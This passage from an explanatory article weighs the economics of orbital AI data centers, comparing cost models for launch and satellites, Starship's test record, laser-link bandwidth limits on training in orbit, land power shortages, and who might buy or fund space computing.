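The launch price changes the estimate 17-fold, compared with only fourfold for the mass. If Turyshev and van Berkel both used $200 per kilogram, their estimates would differ by just $6 billion.

Van Berkel calls $2 billion modest compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion it costs to build a 1 GW data center on land, including chips. But that comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, which have to do the job of the power and cooling equipment a land operator buys.

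### Paying for the spacecraft too

Turyshev does include the cost of the spacecraft. On land, everything except the chips costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If an orbital system weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, its operator can spend at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on launch and spacecraft together to match that. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

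At van Berkel's 10 kg per kilowatt, the limit rises to between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Once launch is cheap, manufacturing becomes the bigger cost. Forethought estimates that replacing a satellite would cost in the low millions of dollars. Even at $1 million, a 2-ton satellite would cost $500 per kilogram, two and a half times van Berkel's launch price. At that rate, building 1 GW of satellites would cost $5 billion at 10 kg per kilowatt and $20 billion at 40 kg per kilowatt.

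Turyshev's limit compares purchase prices, which favors orbit in one way and land in another. A building lasts about 20 years and a satellite about five, but the building's owner has to pay for electricity and staff. Turyshev gives the standard formula for converting a purchase price into a yearly cost:

share of the price to recover each year = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1]

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n the life in years. At 10 percent, the owner must recover 26.4 percent of a satellite's price each year but only 11.7 percent of a building's. Van Berkel puts the running costs of a land data center at about $900 per kilowatt per year. If a satellite has no running costs, it matches land when:

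cost per kilogram = (0.117 × land cost per kilowatt + $900) ÷ (0.264 × mass per kilowatt)

At 40 kg per kilowatt, this gives a limit of $200 to $530 per kilogram, which is tighter than Turyshev's. At AI1's 18 kg per kilowatt, the limit is $440 to $1,180. If SpaceX could build AI1 for $500 per kilogram and launch it for $200 per kilogram, the satellite would match the cost of a data center on land only where power, cooling and buildings cost more than about $21,000 per kilowatt. That figure is within Turyshev's range, so AI1 could plausibly compete with expensive sites on land, but only if few satellites fail early and launch becomes much cheaper.

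Free electricity saves little compared with the cost of building a data center. Van Berkel estimates that power for 1 GW on land costs $600 million a year, or $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life. The five-year total is 5 to 9 percent of the land data center's construction cost. Natick also saved money on cooling, but not enough to pay for the vessel. A better argument for orbit is access to power where the grid can't supply any.

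### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought compares the cost of 1 GW over five years in three land scenarios and three orbital ones. It spreads the cost of land infrastructure over 20 years and assumes computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every scenario. The last column excludes that hardware cost.

| Scenario | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Land, on the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
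| Land, off the grid, solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Land, off the grid, with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At $100 per kilogram, orbit costs only $1.8 billion, or 5 percent, less than the cheapest land option. That advantage would disappear if radiation errors or hot chips forced an operator to use 7 percent more computing hardware for the same work. The margin is wider in the $50 scenario, partly because Forethought also assumes that engineers cut the mass by 54 percent.

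Forethought's model requires a lower launch price than van Berkel's because it assumes heavier satellites. In its slow forecast, 1,095 launches of 150 tons each carry 4 GW, or about 41 kg per kilowatt, which is almost the same as Turyshev's figure.

Forethought also adds a large cost to orbital computing because failed chips cannot be replaced. Assuming that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, it adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and all non-chip hardware. But 38 percent is the share of chips lost by the end of year five. The average loss over the five years is about 20 percent, so buying 25 percent more capacity at the start would deliver the same total computing. Forethought's estimate may therefore be slightly too pessimistic, especially since some failed chips work again after a restart.

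MoffettNathanson estimates that a million AI satellites would cost trillions of dollars, which is a better reason to doubt the size of the plan than the choice to put it in orbit. At Forethought's price, the computing hardware for 120 GW would cost about $3.1 trillion wherever it ran. Launching a million 2.1-ton satellites would add about $420 billion at $200 per kilogram, or $3.2 trillion at $1,500.

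A later forecast is much more optimistic about timing. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) reports that Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, expects SpaceX to have up to 5 GW in orbit by 2028. SpaceX has not announced such a target. Pu's own figures give only 2.8 GW for 10,000 racks, or 280 kW per rack. That is more than twice the 120 kW average of an AI1 satellite, and 10,000 of those satellites would supply 1.2 GW.

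### Starship's record and what it costs to fly

All these forecasts depend on Starship, which had made 15 test flights by mid-November 2026. The first 13 were suborbital. The 14th, in September, reached orbit even though one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

The 15th flight, on November 13, went better. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites and stayed up for most of a day. The launch tower's mechanical arms then caught it on its return, for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster, the rocket's lower stage, but sent it to splash down in the Gulf of Mexico. Dinner (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* that SpaceX had recovered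 three boosters of the original version and reused two, but had recovered none of the current version.

Forethought estimates that a booster costs $60 million to build, an upper stage $30 million, and each flight another $5 million to operate. If both stages fly ten times and carry 150 tons, the cost is:

($6 million + $3 million + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kg ≈ $93 per kilogram

It falls to about $51 with 25 flights each and slightly cheaper operations. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, it is $228. These are SpaceX's own costs, so outside customers would presumably pay more.

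The payload matters as much as reuse. Van Berkel gives a mass of 2,000 kg for each of the newest Starlink satellites, which would put the November flight's payload at about 52 tons, roughly a third of what Forethought assumes. With that payload, launch would cost about $270 per kilogram even if each stage flew ten times. Without any reuse, it would cost about $1,800 per kilogram, no lower than Forethought's figure for launch today. SpaceX may have chosen a light load for a test.

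A fully loaded flight that reuses both stages would be much better evidence of Starship's eventual cost. Google's researchers expected launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram only around the mid-2030s.

SpaceX also needs permission to launch more often. In May 2026, Forethought put the limit under US site approvals at 145 Starship launches a year. At 150 tons per launch, one gigawatt would take 67 launches using van Berkel's mass estimate and 267 using Turyshev's. MoffettNathanson's figure of 3,000 launches a year is about 20 times the limit. That figure is realistic for the full constellation, since replacing 200,000 satellites a year, at 2.1 tons per satellite, would take 2,800 launches.

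Forethought expected orbital data centers to cost the same as those on land within three to five years if Starship stayed on track. Its forecasts range from 4 GW launched during 2031 to as much as 100 GW in operation by the end of 2030. Starship has since met two of its remaining milestones by reaching orbit and bringing back an upper stage, but SpaceX has not yet shown that it can fly the same upper stage repeatedly without costly repairs to its heat shield.

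### Links between satellites

Even with cheap launch, satellites would not be good at every kind of computing. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a land data center with 8,000 satellites that each send data by laser to four or six neighbors. The key measure is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between two halves of a network.

In the kind of training van Berkel considers, each rack or satellite works on its own share of the text, and all of them then average their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), they do about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. This sets a speed limit:

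maximum training speed = bisection bandwidth × 500,000 calculations per byte

| Network | Bisection bandwidth | Limit, in billion billion calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Land data center | 28,800 terabytes per second | 14,400 |
| Satellites with six neighbors | 10 terabytes per second | 5 |
| Satellites with four neighbors | 2.25 terabytes per second | 1.1 |

The racks on land can do only about 2,000 billion billion useful calculations per second, so their network has ample spare capacity. The satellites would train models 400 to 1,800 times more slowly. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in orbit will not be competitive within three years, and that even a ten-year timeline looks optimistic.

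That conclusion assumes laser links like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits per second. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of about 1 km, close enough for links of up to 10 terabits per second. Links that fast would raise the six-neighbor limit to 500, a quarter of the speed on land. Keeping thousands of satellites in such a tight formation would be much harder than keeping 81 in one.

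Better software could also reduce how much data chips need to exchange during training. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to frequent averaging, but Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between averages. In tests on small models, it exchanged about 500 times less data without making the models worse. If that held for the largest models, bandwidth would no longer rule out training in orbit.

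Inference is easier because one satellite can answer a user's request without exchanging data with the others. The link to the ground should also be fast enough. Turyshev calculates that a 100 kW satellite with a 200-gigabit laser could exchange about 148 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At the 0.213 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimate, a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or some 70 megabytes of text, and the link could carry about 2,000 times that. Services that move large amounts of stored data or video would come much closer to the limit.

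The real-estate firm JLL reached the opposite conclusion about training. According to Axios, it thinks orbit suits energy-intensive work that isn't urgent, so training could make more sense there than answering queries. JLL is right that training can tolerate delays in reaching the ground, but the chips used for training also have to communicate constantly with one another, which is the harder problem for large models. Jobs that don't need fast answers or much communication between chips, such as rendering film frames or running many separate simulations, would suit orbit under either view.

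### Power shortages on land

Natick's potential customers could build on shore instead, and according to Brock's sources, they preferred to. SpaceX faces a tighter market. Turyshev cites projections that US data centers will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. Utilities would have to supply another 17 to 46 GW on average, where data centers can use it.

Connecting a new site to the grid can take up to five years in many parts of the United States, according to Forethought. Local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. In October 2026, DCD reported that a state senator in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, had proposed a three-year moratorium on new ones.

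Delay is expensive because chips lose value while they sit unused. If chips improve by 30 percent a year, $25.6 billion of idle hardware loses about $6 billion in value in the first year. A company in that position might pay more for computing it could start sooner.

But the company could avoid the grid without going to orbit. xAI, Musk's own AI developer, opened a data center in Memphis in 122 days and powered it partly with gas turbines on the site. Turbines now have long waiting lists too, but Forethought's most expensive land option, off the grid with full battery backup, costs only $4.9 billion more per gigawatt than a grid connection. That puts a rough ceiling on how much extra a customer should pay for orbit just because power is scarce, unless permits and land are also unavailable.

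Scarcity therefore makes SpaceX's case stronger than Natick's, but it doesn't show that Earth is running out of places to put data centers. The right test is still Farrar's, which is whether orbit makes economic sense compared with adding capacity on the ground. That comparison should include off-grid sites as well as those waiting for a grid connection.

### Who would buy computing in orbit

SpaceX already has one likely customer in xAI, which it acquired in February 2026. It can run xAI's work on its own satellites without persuading anyone else to buy. Microsoft's cloud business could similarly have bought Natick's vessels, but Microsoft chose not to do this. Use by xAI would show that the satellites work and could help SpaceX bring down costs, but it would be weak evidence of demand because SpaceX would be both buyer and seller.

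Contracts for SpaceX's computers on land don't establish demand for computing in orbit either, because a customer who rents one has not agreed to use a satellite. An outside customer's binding commitment to buy computing from orbit at a stated price would be stronger evidence. Turyshev, van Berkel and Forethought all estimate costs, but none starts from a price that a customer has agreed to pay.

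Customers with spacecraft already in orbit have a clearer reason to buy computing there than customers on Earth. Turyshev considers processing satellite data the strongest early use, because a computer in orbit can discard cloudy images or pick out the important ones before sending anything down. Computing inside a communications network comes next, since it can share the network's spacecraft and ground stations. General computing for people on Earth comes last because it gains little from being in orbit.

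*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) uses illustrative numbers for a spacecraft that must detect a cyberattack within 250 milliseconds. A data center on Earth would take 320 milliseconds and cost $0.40 per task, while one in orbit would take 180 milliseconds and cost $1.60. The operator would have good reason to pay four times as much because the cheaper option would miss the deadline. Natick had no comparable customers on the seabed.

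This supports Rousseau's view that orbital computing will be a niche business, but niche demand could not use all the capacity of the constellations that companies have proposed. According to Rising (2026), in *Data Centers in Space*, Starcloud hopes to sell computing to other satellites and has applied to launch 88,000 of its own, with a total power of 20 GW. By van Berkel's figures, the roughly 11,000 Starlink satellites now in orbit generate at most about 0.44 GW in total. Starcloud would need to serve customers on Earth to use close to 20 GW.

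Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space construction company Rendezvous Robotics, told Axios that the first orbital data centers would probably be modest. She expects AI computing spread across Starlink satellites within five years and purpose-built installations perhaps within ten. Huang's advice to work on the ground first fits that timetable, although Nvidia is already preparing hardware for orbit. Forethought doubts that orbit will matter much before 2030 but thinks it could host much or even most of the new computing capacity built during the 2030s.

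### Who pays to reach that scale

Microsoft decided not to spend the tens of billions of dollars that Brock says undersea data centers would have needed to become cheap. SpaceX went public partly to raise money for orbital computing, so its shareholders now bear a risk that Microsoft chose not to impose on its own shareholders.

Even the $75 billion that Reuters thought the offering might raise would pay for only about 2 GW at Forethought's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. That is some 18,000 satellites of AI1's size, or less than 2 percent of the planned million. The estimate already assumes that launch costs $100 per kilogram. SpaceX would need income from the early satellites, or much more outside money, to build the rest.

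SpaceX has an advantage over Microsoft because most of the money spent on Starship would be useful even if orbital computing failed. The rocket can also launch Starlink satellites and other companies' cargo, whereas Natick's pressure vessels had no other purpose. Forethought adds that SpaceX may have a strategic reason to accept early losses, because it could establish itself in the market before any competitor has a rocket as cheap as Starship.

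SpaceX's rivals are in a weaker position. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed Project Sunrise, which would have more than 50,000 satellites. Its New Glenn rocket carries 45 tons, and Forethought reports that Blue Origin shelved a reusable upper stage. Google makes its own AI chips and could itself use the computing from its Suncatcher project, but it would have to buy launches, perhaps from SpaceX.

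SpaceX was more cautious with investors than Musk has been in public. In February 2026, when SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. In the company's May 2026 filing, which van Berkel quotes, SpaceX warned that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine."
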